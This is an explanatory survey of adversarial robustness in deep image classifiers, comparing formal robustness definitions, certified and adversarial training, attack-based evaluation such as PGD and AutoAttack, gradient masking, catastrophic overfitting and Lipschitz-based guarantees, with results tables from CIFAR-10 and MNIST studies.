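# Does a formal robustness definition predict empirical robustness in deep classifiers?

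## What is compared: definitions, certificates, attacks and corruptions

An image classifier is a program, today usually a deep neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Networks that label nearly all ordinary test pictures correctly can still mislabel slightly altered versions of them. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes changes that a person cannot see and that fool state-of-the-art networks with high probability. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Much of the work on resisting adversarial examples starts from a formal definition, which specifies the changes that count as small and requires that none of them alters the label. Some training methods aim at that definition directly. The resulting networks may or may not also withstand actual attacks or blur from an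 out-of-focus camera, but the literature uses "robustness" for meeting the definition, withstanding attacks and coping with blur.

### Scores, margins and perturbation sets

A classifier computes a function f that turns an image x, which is a list of pixel values, into one score per class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. If y is the correct class, the margin is

margin(x, y) = f(x)_y − max over j ≠ y of f(x)_j,

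that is, the score of the correct class minus the best score among the others. A positive margin means a correct prediction and a negative one means an error, so an attacker's job is to push the margin below zero.

The perturbation set contains the changes the attacker may make, usually every change of size at most ε in some norm. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm measures Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Image files commonly store each pixel value as an integer from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. In the ℓ∞ norm, ε = 8/255 therefore lets every pixel value change by up to 8 on the original scale.

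That is the usual ℓ∞ radius for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard, uses it and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Work on certificates often also uses an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are mostly near black or near white, the usual ℓ∞ radii are much larger, at 0.1 and 0.3.

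Neither of the two usual CIFAR-10 perturbation sets, ℓ∞ with radius 8/255 and ℓ2 with radius 0.5, contains the other, so robustness to one does not imply robustness to the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 produces a perturbation of Euclidean length about 1.74, far more than 0.5. An ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.5 can change a single value by half the scale, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ set permits.

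Choosing a radius assumes that changes up to that size leave the true label unchanged. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) gives some support for this assumption. It found that the closest pair of differently labelled images in the CIFAR-10 training set is 0.212 apart in ℓ∞, nearly seven times the radius 8/255. At that radius, the perturbation sets around differently labelled training images do not overlap, so the definition does not require two labels for the same image. Croce and colleagues still call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient.

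### A stable label can be a wrong label

A classifier is locally robust at x if its predicted label stays the same for every perturbation in the set. The label need not be correct, so a network that classifies a photograph of a cat as "dog" under every perturbation in the set is locally robust at that photograph.

The extreme case is a classifier that gives every input the same label. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2020), in *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness*, postulate that this constant classifier is maximally robust, because they treat robustness and accuracy as separate properties. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, use the robustness radius, which is the distance from an input x to the nearest input that receives a different label. They observe that only a constant classifier can keep this radius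 above some fixed positive value everywhere, because any other classifier has a boundary between labels, and the radius is close to zero for inputs next to it. They therefore require robustness only at inputs that the data distribution produces, and they also require the correct label. They call this combination astuteness. A classifier is astute at an image if it gives the correct label at every point of the perturbation set, and its robust accuracy is the share of test images at which it is astute.

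De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, and Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, include the correct label in their definitions of local robustness. Wang and Yang use "astute" for what these papers call locally robust. The difference also matters for certificates, because a method can prove a prediction stable even when the predicted class is wrong, as Wong and Kolter (2017) point out about their own method in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*.

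Tibo and colleagues also postulate that robustness should depend on the classifier and the task, not on the tool used to measure it. On this view, an attack's success rate is an estimate of robustness. Once the network, test images, norm and radius are fixed, robust accuracy is a definite number, even if nobody can compute it.

### The worst-case training problem

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss at each image by the largest loss anywhere in its perturbation set S:

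minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation. This formulation is appealing because a small enough inner maximum rules out every allowed attack, including those not yet invented. For the standard cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, a maximum below log 2 (about 0.69) is small enough. The correct class then has more than half of the probability at every point of the set, so no other class can have a higher probability.

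The inner maximum is very hard to compute. Most of these networks consist of linear steps separated by ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The problem is easy for any fixed pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, because the network is then linear, but n ReLUs allow up to 2^n patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Its test networks, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, had 300 ReLUs each, enough for about 2 × 10^90 patterns. The solver made them manageable by eliminating most of the ReLUs as it ran, and later verifiers are much more capable. Still, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training, allowed their verifier up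 to 1,000 seconds per image. Training would require an exact answer for every training image, recomputed after each parameter update.

Two approximations of the worst-case loss are in common use, one a lower bound and the other an upper bound. Adversarial training minimises the lower bound. It runs an attack, typically projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several steps up the gradient of the loss while staying inside the perturbation set. It then trains on the loss at the point x_adv that the attack returns. Because x_adv is only one point in the set, the loss there cannot exceed the worst-case loss, which is the maximum over the whole set.

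Certified training starts from the score differences f(x′)_y − f(x′)_j, one for each wrong class j. A fast verifier computes a number that each difference provably never falls below, wherever x′ lies in the set. Cross-entropy depends only on these differences, and it rises whenever one of them shrinks. Inserting the proved minimum for each difference therefore gives a loss at least as large as the true maximum. Written together:

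L(attack) ≤ L(worst case) ≤ L(verified).

Suppose a network has two classes and its smallest margin anywhere in the set is 0.4. An attack finds a point with margin 1.1, and a verifier proves only that the margin never drops below −0.3. The cross-entropy losses, log(1 + e^−margin), are then 0.29 for the attack, 0.51 for the true worst case and 0.85 for the verifier. The network is correct over the whole set, so no attack can succeed, but the verifier's bound is too loose to prove the image safe.

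The verified loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low verified loss guarantees that the worst-case loss is at least as low. A low attack loss gives no such guarantee, because training may have produced a network on which that attack fails to find the worst inputs. But the upper bound is loose, so it penalises the network for failures that no input in the set can cause, and Kaulen and colleagues note that networks from certified training generally do far worse on clean images than conventionally trained ones. Many recent methods minimise a weighted mixture of the two losses. This mixture is not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so any certificate for such a network has to come from a verifier that runs after training.

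### Three accuracies in a fixed order

Take one network, one norm, one radius and one set of test images. If a verifier has proved that the network labels an image correctly over the whole perturbation set, that image counts towards robust accuracy by definition. And if the network is right at every point of the set, it is right at whichever point an attack returns, so the image also survives the attack. The certified images thus form a subset of the robustly classified ones, which form a subset of the survivors. Dividing each count by the number of test images gives

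certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy.

Clean accuracy is at least as high as all three, because the perturbation set includes the unaltered image. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) states that accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, is never below certified accuracy.

Suppose a network correctly labels 800 of 1,000 clean test images, 600 are still correct after an attack, and a verifier certifies 450. Robust accuracy then lies between 45% and 60%. The network fails on 400 images, 200 that it mislabeled when clean and 200 that it mislabeled only after the attack. The remaining 150 survived the attack but were not certified, so whether the network is robust on them is unknown. A stronger attack might break some of these, and a better verifier might certify some. Either would narrow the interval without changing the network's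 robust accuracy.

The ordering between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is guaranteed only when all its conditions hold. For example, certified accuracy at 2/255 can be higher or lower than accuracy under attack at 8/255, because they concern different perturbation sets. If an attack succeeds on a certified image within the certified set, the proof or the code contains a mistake.

Mao and colleagues report clean, certified and attack accuracy for the same networks. The table gives three of their results on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a certified training method that computes lower and upper bounds for every neuron. MTL-IBP mixes the IBP loss with an attack loss.

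| Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 88.67% | ≈0% | 72.41% |
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

The interval for the IBP network is 0.11 percentage points wide, so its robust accuracy is known almost exactly. The interval for MTL-IBP is a little over three points. The certificate for the PGD network is close to useless. Its entry of "≈0" means that the verifier certified none of the first ten images within its time limit, a result that depends as much on the verifier as on the network. Croce and colleagues leave certified figures out of their leaderboard because lower bounds often badly underestimate the robustness of networks that weren't trained for certification.

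### Common corruptions

Fog, blur and sensor noise also change images, but nobody chooses them to fool a particular network. Corruption accuracy is an average over such changes, where robust accuracy depends on the worst one. The standard test sets follow Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Their ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions:

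- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

CIFAR-10-C is the companion edition for CIFAR-10.

MNIST-C (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) is the corresponding benchmark for handwritten digits. Its 15 corruptions, chosen from 31 candidates, are shot noise, impulse noise, glass blur, motion blur, shear, scaling, rotation, brightness, translation, an inverted stripe, fog, spatter, dotted lines, zigzags and an edge filter. None of them stays within a small norm ball. The stripe, for instance, turns black pixels white, which changes them by 1.0, while the largest radius commonly used for MNIST is 0.3.

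Researchers are not supposed to train on the test corruptions, because doing so can raise accuracy much more than training on other corruptions does. On MNIST-C, a plain network averaged 91.21% accuracy over the 15 corruptions. Mu and Gilmer raised the average to 99.15% by fine-tuning the network on the same corruption they then tested, but only to 92.58% by fine-tuning it on all 31 corruptions except the tested one.

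Corruption accuracy also depends on both a network's accuracy on clean images and how much accuracy it loses when the images degrade. Hendrycks and Dietterich separate the two by measuring both total error on corrupted images and the rise in error from clean to corrupted images, each relative to AlexNet, an older network. ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-C averaged 76.7% of AlexNet's, but its rise in error averaged 105% of AlexNet's, so most of the gain came from better clean accuracy. Clean accuracy also confounds any comparison that includes certified networks, since theirs is often much lower.

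### What it means for a formal criterion to predict robustness

The claim that a formal criterion "predicts" robustness can concern a guarantee, a ranking or transfer, and each kind of claim needs different support.

A certificate for a given image guarantees that no attack inside the stated set will succeed against that network. This follows by logic, so attack experiments can only expose errors in the implementation. The certificate covers only one network, one image and one set, and that network is sometimes not quite the one a reader would expect. Randomized smoothing, for example, classifies by majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. Its certificates are probabilistic and apply to the smoothed classifier, as *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) notes. They do not cover the underlying network when it runs without the noise.

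The ranking version of the claim is that training methods with better scores on the formal criterion also do better under attack. The ordering of the three accuracies does not imply this, so whether it holds, and for which methods and radii, has to be tested. One method could score 45% certified and 50% under attack while another scores 30% and 60%, and both would satisfy the ordering. In the CIFAR-10 table, MTL-IBP beats IBP on both measures, but the PGD network has the worst certified accuracy and the best attack accuracy. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that the best certified models still have a worse trade-off between accuracy and robustness than models that are robust only empirically.

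Read as transfer, the claim extends beyond the perturbation set to corruptions such as fog and blur. A small theorem by Tibo and colleagues shows what a proof of such transfer would need. Suppose a classifier has clean accuracy α, and a corruption changes the true label of a share η of images and the prediction on a share δ. Accuracy on the corrupted images is then at least α − η − δ. For example, if a digit classifier has 95% clean accuracy and fog changes its prediction on 10% of images but never changes the true digit, it must classify at least 85% of the fogged images correctly. But δ must be the rate for fog itself, and a certificate over a small ℓ∞ ball does not bound that rate because the fogged images lie outside the ball.

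Whether adversarial robustness transfers to corruptions is also an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. On MNIST-C, Mu and Gilmer found that a network trained against PGD attacks averaged 80.06% accuracy, about eleven points below the plain network's 91.21%. They also note that adversarial training dramatically improves accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

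## How attacks estimate robustness and when they overstate it

Attack accuracy counts an image as robustly classified whenever the attack fails, even if an adversarial example exists and the search was too weak to find it. How much this overstates robustness depends on the attack, and published estimates have sometimes been wrong by tens of percentage points.

### One gradient step: FGSM

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇L, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), computes this gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

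x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L(f(x), y)).

The formula is the exact solution if the loss is linear across the perturbation set. Each pixel value then affects the loss independently, so the worst perturbation changes each one as much as the set permits. For a linear classifier, this reduces the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the margin falls by about 9.6 at a radius of 8/255 and an average absolute weight of 0.1, although each value contributes only about 0.003 on average.

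Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, and no other perturbation of that size could have increased the loss on any image more. In a deep network the loss is curved, so FGSM's effectiveness depends on how accurate its linear approximation of the loss is.

### Many steps: PGD

PGD recomputes the gradient at every step. It usually starts at a random point x_0 in the perturbation set and repeats

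x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(f(x_t), y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π moves any point that has left the set back to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ set, Π simply clips each pixel's change to the range from −ε to ε. The result depends on the starting point, so evaluators often run PGD several times and count an image as broken if any run succeeds. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, used 50 steps and 10 restarts, or up to 500 gradient computations per image where FGSM needs one.

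Mądry and colleagues looked for signs that PGD stops short of the maximum loss. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at widely separated points with nearly equal losses and no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find a much higher loss, but conceded that isolated higher peaks could exist. Because their evidence came from networks trained normally or against PGD, it is weaker support for trusting PGD on a network whose gradients behave differently.

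### Gradient masking

Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 keeps their order the same at every point, so the predicted labels and robust accuracy don't change. But the probability of the correct class becomes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction in which to change the input.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 network with this problem. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%, and an improved version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss reduced that only to 79.67%. Other attacks reduced it to about 40%. Dividing the scores by a constant made PGD effective again.

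Gradient masking occurs when a network provides no useful gradient even though adversarial examples still exist. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that an attack's failure does not mean the space of adversarial perturbations has shrunk.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, traced masking in published defences to three kinds of design and found a way around each:

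- Some defences include a step with no usable derivative, such as a non-differentiable filter that cleans the image. The attacker runs the defence unchanged to get the scores, but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- Others act at random, so a single gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages gradients over many random draws.
- A long chain of repeated computations can make the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid the chain.

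"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and its new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. PGD adversarial training was one of the two that did not rely on masking.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five symptoms of masking. A single-step attack may beat a multi-step one, an attack without gradients may beat one that uses them, or random sampling may find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. The attack's success rate may also not rise with ε, or not reach 100% when ε has no limit. Any of these suggests a faulty search, but their absence is only weak evidence of a sound one. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) studied defences that inject noise into the network and concluded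 that the five symptoms do not cover every case.

By 2020 nearly all new defences had been tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still circumvented all thirteen that they examined. One of these, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny input changes alter which outputs are kept, so the scores jump and the gradient at a point describes only a tiny region around it. The defence's designers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a version that also used adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations, and accuracy fell to 0.16%, far below that of adversarial training alone.

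### AutoAttack

Tailoring an attack takes skill, and a defence's own designers have little incentive to do it well. Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks with fixed settings into a suite that anyone can run without tuning:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when too few recent steps have raised the loss or the best value has stalled, then resumes from the best point so far.
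- APGD-DLR uses the same search on a different loss, the negative of the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all scores by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, which removes the masking described above. AutoAttack runs a variant aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, instead of the highest loss within a fixed radius.
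- Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help. It needs only the network's scores, so masked gradients do not affect it.

An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The table gives Croce and Hein's results for three CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ radius of about 8/255.

| Network | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
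|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Network with oversized scores | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

On the PGD-trained network, the three gradient attacks agree to within half a percentage point. On each of the other networks, at least one attack fails badly while another works, and nobody could have known in advance which would fail. The attacks also break partly different images, so accuracy against all of them combined is lower than against any single one. Across 49 networks, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original publication for all but one, and the gap exceeded ten points for 13. For the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, and the original evaluation had used PGD with 180 restarts.

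AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test. The k-Winners-Take-All network kept 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, while one with the same defence kept 0.16% under the tailored attack of Tramèr and colleagues. Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) partly counters that claim with a tool that assembles attacks from reusable parts of earlier ones. On 10 of 24 defences, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack.

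Five years later, AutoAttack is still the usual way to measure robustness, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as RobustBench's standard tool. Some researchers shorten it to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB and cuts the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40, which gives accuracies about half a point above the leaderboard's. Using PGD alone can overstate robustness by much more. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), networks trained with one fast method scored 51.31% under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

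The review *Auto-ART* (2026) calls the state of reliable evaluation "contested and evolving". It cites evidence that even TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can mask gradients at some batch sizes and learning rates. Another review, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), warns against using off-the-shelf attack implementations without validating them. An AutoAttack score is therefore more reliable for a plainly trained network than for one with random, discontinuous or image-cleaning components, which should also be tested with an adaptive attack.

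### Catastrophic overfitting

Gradient masking can also arise unintentionally during training. Adversarial training with N steps of PGD is typically N times slower than ordinary training, so replacing PGD with FGSM, which takes a single step, saves time. When Wong and colleagues trained a network with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reached 85.18% clean accuracy but 0.00% accuracy under PGD. They named this failure catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on single-step attacks suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks while remaining accurate against the attack used in training.

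Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one such run. For about 23 passes through the training data, FGSM worked nearly as well as PGD, and the average loss that PGD found was never more than 5% higher than FGSM's. Then accuracy under PGD abruptly fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

The collapse occurs because the loss stops being locally linear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its perturbation set. It is 1 if the loss is linear there and near 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. Gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 when the collapse occurred. Training had lowered the loss only at the one corner of the set that FGSM returned, and the objective did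 not constrain it elsewhere. The loss became so curved that the gradient at the image no longer pointed towards the damaging corners.

The collapse also occurred in a shallow network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, which are small pattern detectors that slide across the image. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified noise, and setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters that were responsible.

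Wong and colleagues' remedy was to start FGSM from a random point with a slightly larger step, which gave 46.06% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the same method collapsed to 0% at 10/255. They argued that the random start helps only because it shortens the average perturbation, and the linear approximation is better over short distances. With early stopping in both cases, plain FGSM with its step cut to 7/255 reached 45.35%, close to the 45.60% with the random start. Their own method, GradAlign, adds a penalty for misaligned gradients. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255, but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. Losses from certified training can also prevent the collapse.

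*FastAT Benchmark* (2026) still calls this problem a central obstacle for fast adversarial training. However, *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found that fine-tuning pretrained networks with FGSM stayed stable at a radius where training from scratch collapsed.

The collapsed network is the clearest case of an empirical score differing from the formal property. It scored 86.7% under one attack but 0.0% under PGD. Accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the network was robust on practically no test image.

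### Complete verification and its time limits

Given enough time, a complete verifier can determine whether any image is robust. It begins with two quick checks, a lower bound on the margin and an attack. If neither is conclusive, the verifier picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative within the perturbation set and treats the two cases separately. The ReLU is linear in each case, so the bounds become tighter.

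Take a toy network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the margin

m(x) = ReLU(x) − x + 0.5.

ReLU(x) is at least 0 and −x is at least −1, so adding the separate limits proves only that m ≥ −0.5. This is inconclusive because the limits were computed separately, though both terms depend on the same x. Splitting the problem into two cases settles it. If x ≥ 0, then ReLU(x) = x and the margin is exactly 0.5. If x ≤ 0, then ReLU(x) = 0 and the margin is 0.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. The margin is positive in both cases, which completes the proof. With −0.1 in place of 0.5, the margin would be −0.1 throughout the case x ≥ 0, and any point in it would be a counterexample.

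The procedure always finishes, because the problem is easy once every ReLU is fixed, but each split can double the number of cases. The modern verifiers that Mao and colleagues describe use fast approximate bounds to rule out whole groups of cases at once, yet their running time still grows exponentially with network size. Evaluators therefore set a time limit, and images still undecided when it expires count as failures in certified accuracy.

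How often this happens depends heavily on training. On MNIST at radius 0.1, Mao and colleagues' IBP network had 98.27% attack accuracy and 98.26% certified accuracy. Their PGD-trained network had 98.97% attack accuracy but about zero certified accuracy, as was also the case on CIFAR-10. Unlike PGD training, certified training is designed to keep the bounds tight.

The gap between the two measured accuracies thus has two parts:

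attack accuracy − certified accuracy = (attack accuracy − robust accuracy) + (robust accuracy − certified accuracy).

The first bracket contains the images on which the attack missed an adversarial example, and the second contains those on which the network is robust but the verifier found no proof. The size of each part cannot be determined from the gap alone. For the network that collapsed under FGSM training, the whole 86.7-point gap between FGSM accuracy and certified accuracy comes from adversarial examples that FGSM missed. For a certified MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested, accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96% and the verified bound was 93.32%, so neither part can exceed 0.64 points.

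Large PGD-trained networks are hard to assess because the gap between their attack accuracy and verified accuracy is nearly as large as the attack accuracy itself. Most of this gap probably comes from loose proofs. Stronger attacks have lowered the estimates for such networks by only a few points, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that researchers have formally verified small adversarially trained networks. For an individual undecided image, however, neither observation rules out an adversarial example that every attack has missed.

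## Local smoothness: the theorem, the training penalties and the measured link to robustness

An attack tries individual points in the perturbation set, while a verifier bounds the scores over the whole set. Another approach is to limit how fast the scores can change near an image. If they change slowly and the correct class scores well above the others, no small perturbation can change the prediction. Several training methods penalise rapid change for this reason, and researchers have also used measured smoothness to predict how well a network withstands attacks.

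### The guarantee: margin divided by slope

A score f_i has local Lipschitz constant L around an image x if, for every point x′ in some neighbourhood of x,

|f_i(x′) − f_i(x)| ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖.

In words, the score changes by at most L times the distance moved. Suppose this holds for every score, and that the margin at x is m > 0. After a move of length d, the correct class's score has fallen by at most Ld, and each rival's score has risen by at most Ld. The new margin is therefore at least m − 2Ld, which is positive whenever

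d < m / (2L).

The label cannot change within that radius if L holds over a neighbourhood at least that large. For example, a margin of 3 and an ℓ∞ constant of 40 give a radius of 0.0375, which covers the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, or about 0.031. With the same constant, a margin of 2 gives a radius of 0.025, which is too small to cover it.

The Lipschitz constant should be local because a global one has to hold everywhere, including the steep regions between classes. Finlay and Oberman (2019) note in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* that the global bound can be quite poor even for networks with a small Lipschitz constant.

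The guarantee depends on the ratio of m to L, so L alone does not predict robustness. Multiplying all scores by ten multiplies both m and L by ten and leaves every label unchanged. The smoothest model is the constant classifier, with L = 0, which *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes as useless for prediction. With ten equally common classes, its robust accuracy is 10% at any radius.

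A network with a large L can still be robust, because the guarantee is a sufficient condition for robustness but not a necessary one. For example, adding the same steep function to all ten scores can make L arbitrarily large, but it doesn't change the differences between the scores, so every input keeps its predicted label.

In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) argue that the local Lipschitz constant is directly related to whether a predicted label is stable, but only indirectly to robust accuracy, which also requires the label to be correct. In their experiments, stability declined during training. Wider networks were more accurate on clean images but less stable, so a network of intermediate width was slightly more accurate under attack than the widest.

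### Separated classes admit a smooth, robust classifier

A smooth classifier can be accurate only if the classes are far enough apart for its scores to change gradually between them. Yang and colleagues call a dataset r-separated if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart. In CIFAR-10, training images with different labels are at least 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ distance, so r is 0.106, more than three times the attack radius of 0.031. Test images are at least 0.220 from any training image with a different label. MNIST has a minimum distance of 0.737 and an attack radius of 0.1. SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, has a minimum distance of 0.094 once three duplicate or noisy images are left out, and an attack radius of 0.031.

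They then prove that r-separated classes admit a classifier that is accurate, robust to radius r and locally smooth. The proof constructs one. Up to a constant factor, the score of each class is minus the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class:

f_i(x) = −dist(x, class i).

Moving the input by d changes its distance to any class by at most d, so L = 1. An image of class y is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other, so its margin is at least 2r. The guarantee m/(2L) then gives a radius of at least r.

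This result counters the argument that accuracy and robustness inevitably conflict. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where they do. Inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label alternates between neighbouring intervals of length ε. The classifier that is always right on clean inputs can be fooled at every point, so its robust error is 100%, while a classifier that always gives the same label has an error of 50% with or without an attacker. The intervals touch, so the classes are not separated as they are in the common image benchmarks, where the attack radii are small.

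The theorem does not show how to find such a classifier from training data. The classifier's scores use the distance to every possible member of a class, including images nobody has collected. With only the training images, the rule becomes nearest-neighbour classification, which gives an input the label of the closest training image. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports that classifiers of this type reach only around 35% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. It describes the gap between existing methods and what the theorem allows as "still huge".

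Separation ensures that a robust classifier exists, but not that the labels follow a pattern that training can find. When Yang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels for comparison, the closest differently labelled training pair was still 0.125 apart, about four times the attack radius. The average distance from a training image to the nearest one with another label was 0.476 with random labels and 0.479 with the real ones. The theorem therefore also provides a smooth, robust classifier for the randomly labelled training images, although no method could learn to predict random labels for new images.

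The same limit applies to their demonstration with real networks. They trained a standard network on the CIFAR-10 test set, where it reached 100.00% clean accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under attack. This shows that such networks can represent a robust solution for those 10,000 images, but it doesn't show that they can learn one that works on other images.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, trace the tradeoff to limited data. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave a higher clean error than ordinary training, but the difference shrank as the training set grew. They illustrate the cause by fitting a curve to a staircase. A straight line through a few points follows the staircase fairly well. The staircase is flat around each of those points, but requiring the curve to be flat there too can make the smoothest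 fit worse, with large errors where there are few data.

### Four training objectives

**Gradient regularization** adds a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the image:

L(f(x), y) + β · ‖∇L(f(x), y)‖².

The gradient norm to penalise depends on the attack. If the loss is linear, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation, as with FGSM, raises it by ε times the gradient's ℓ1 norm, the sum of its absolute entries. Finlay and Oberman therefore penalise the ℓ1 norm against ℓ∞ attacks and the Euclidean norm against ℓ2 attacks. To avoid differentiating the gradient itself, they take one short step along it and measure how much the loss changes. On ImageNet, training with this method was only about 50% slower than usual.

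They also prove what a small gradient leaves out. Suppose the network is always right while its loss is below a threshold ℓ₀. No perturbation of size ε can then cause an error if

ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) − ω(ε) ≥ ε · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖,

where ω(ε) is the largest amount by which the linear approximation underestimates the loss. A small gradient is thus one of three conditions. The loss must also be well below the threshold, and it must be nearly linear across the set. A network that shrinks its gradients and its distance from the threshold together gains nothing, which is one way to produce gradient masking.

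**Local linearity regularization (LLR)** targets the linearity condition. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define γ as the largest error of the linear approximation anywhere in the perturbation set:

γ = max over δ of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x)|.

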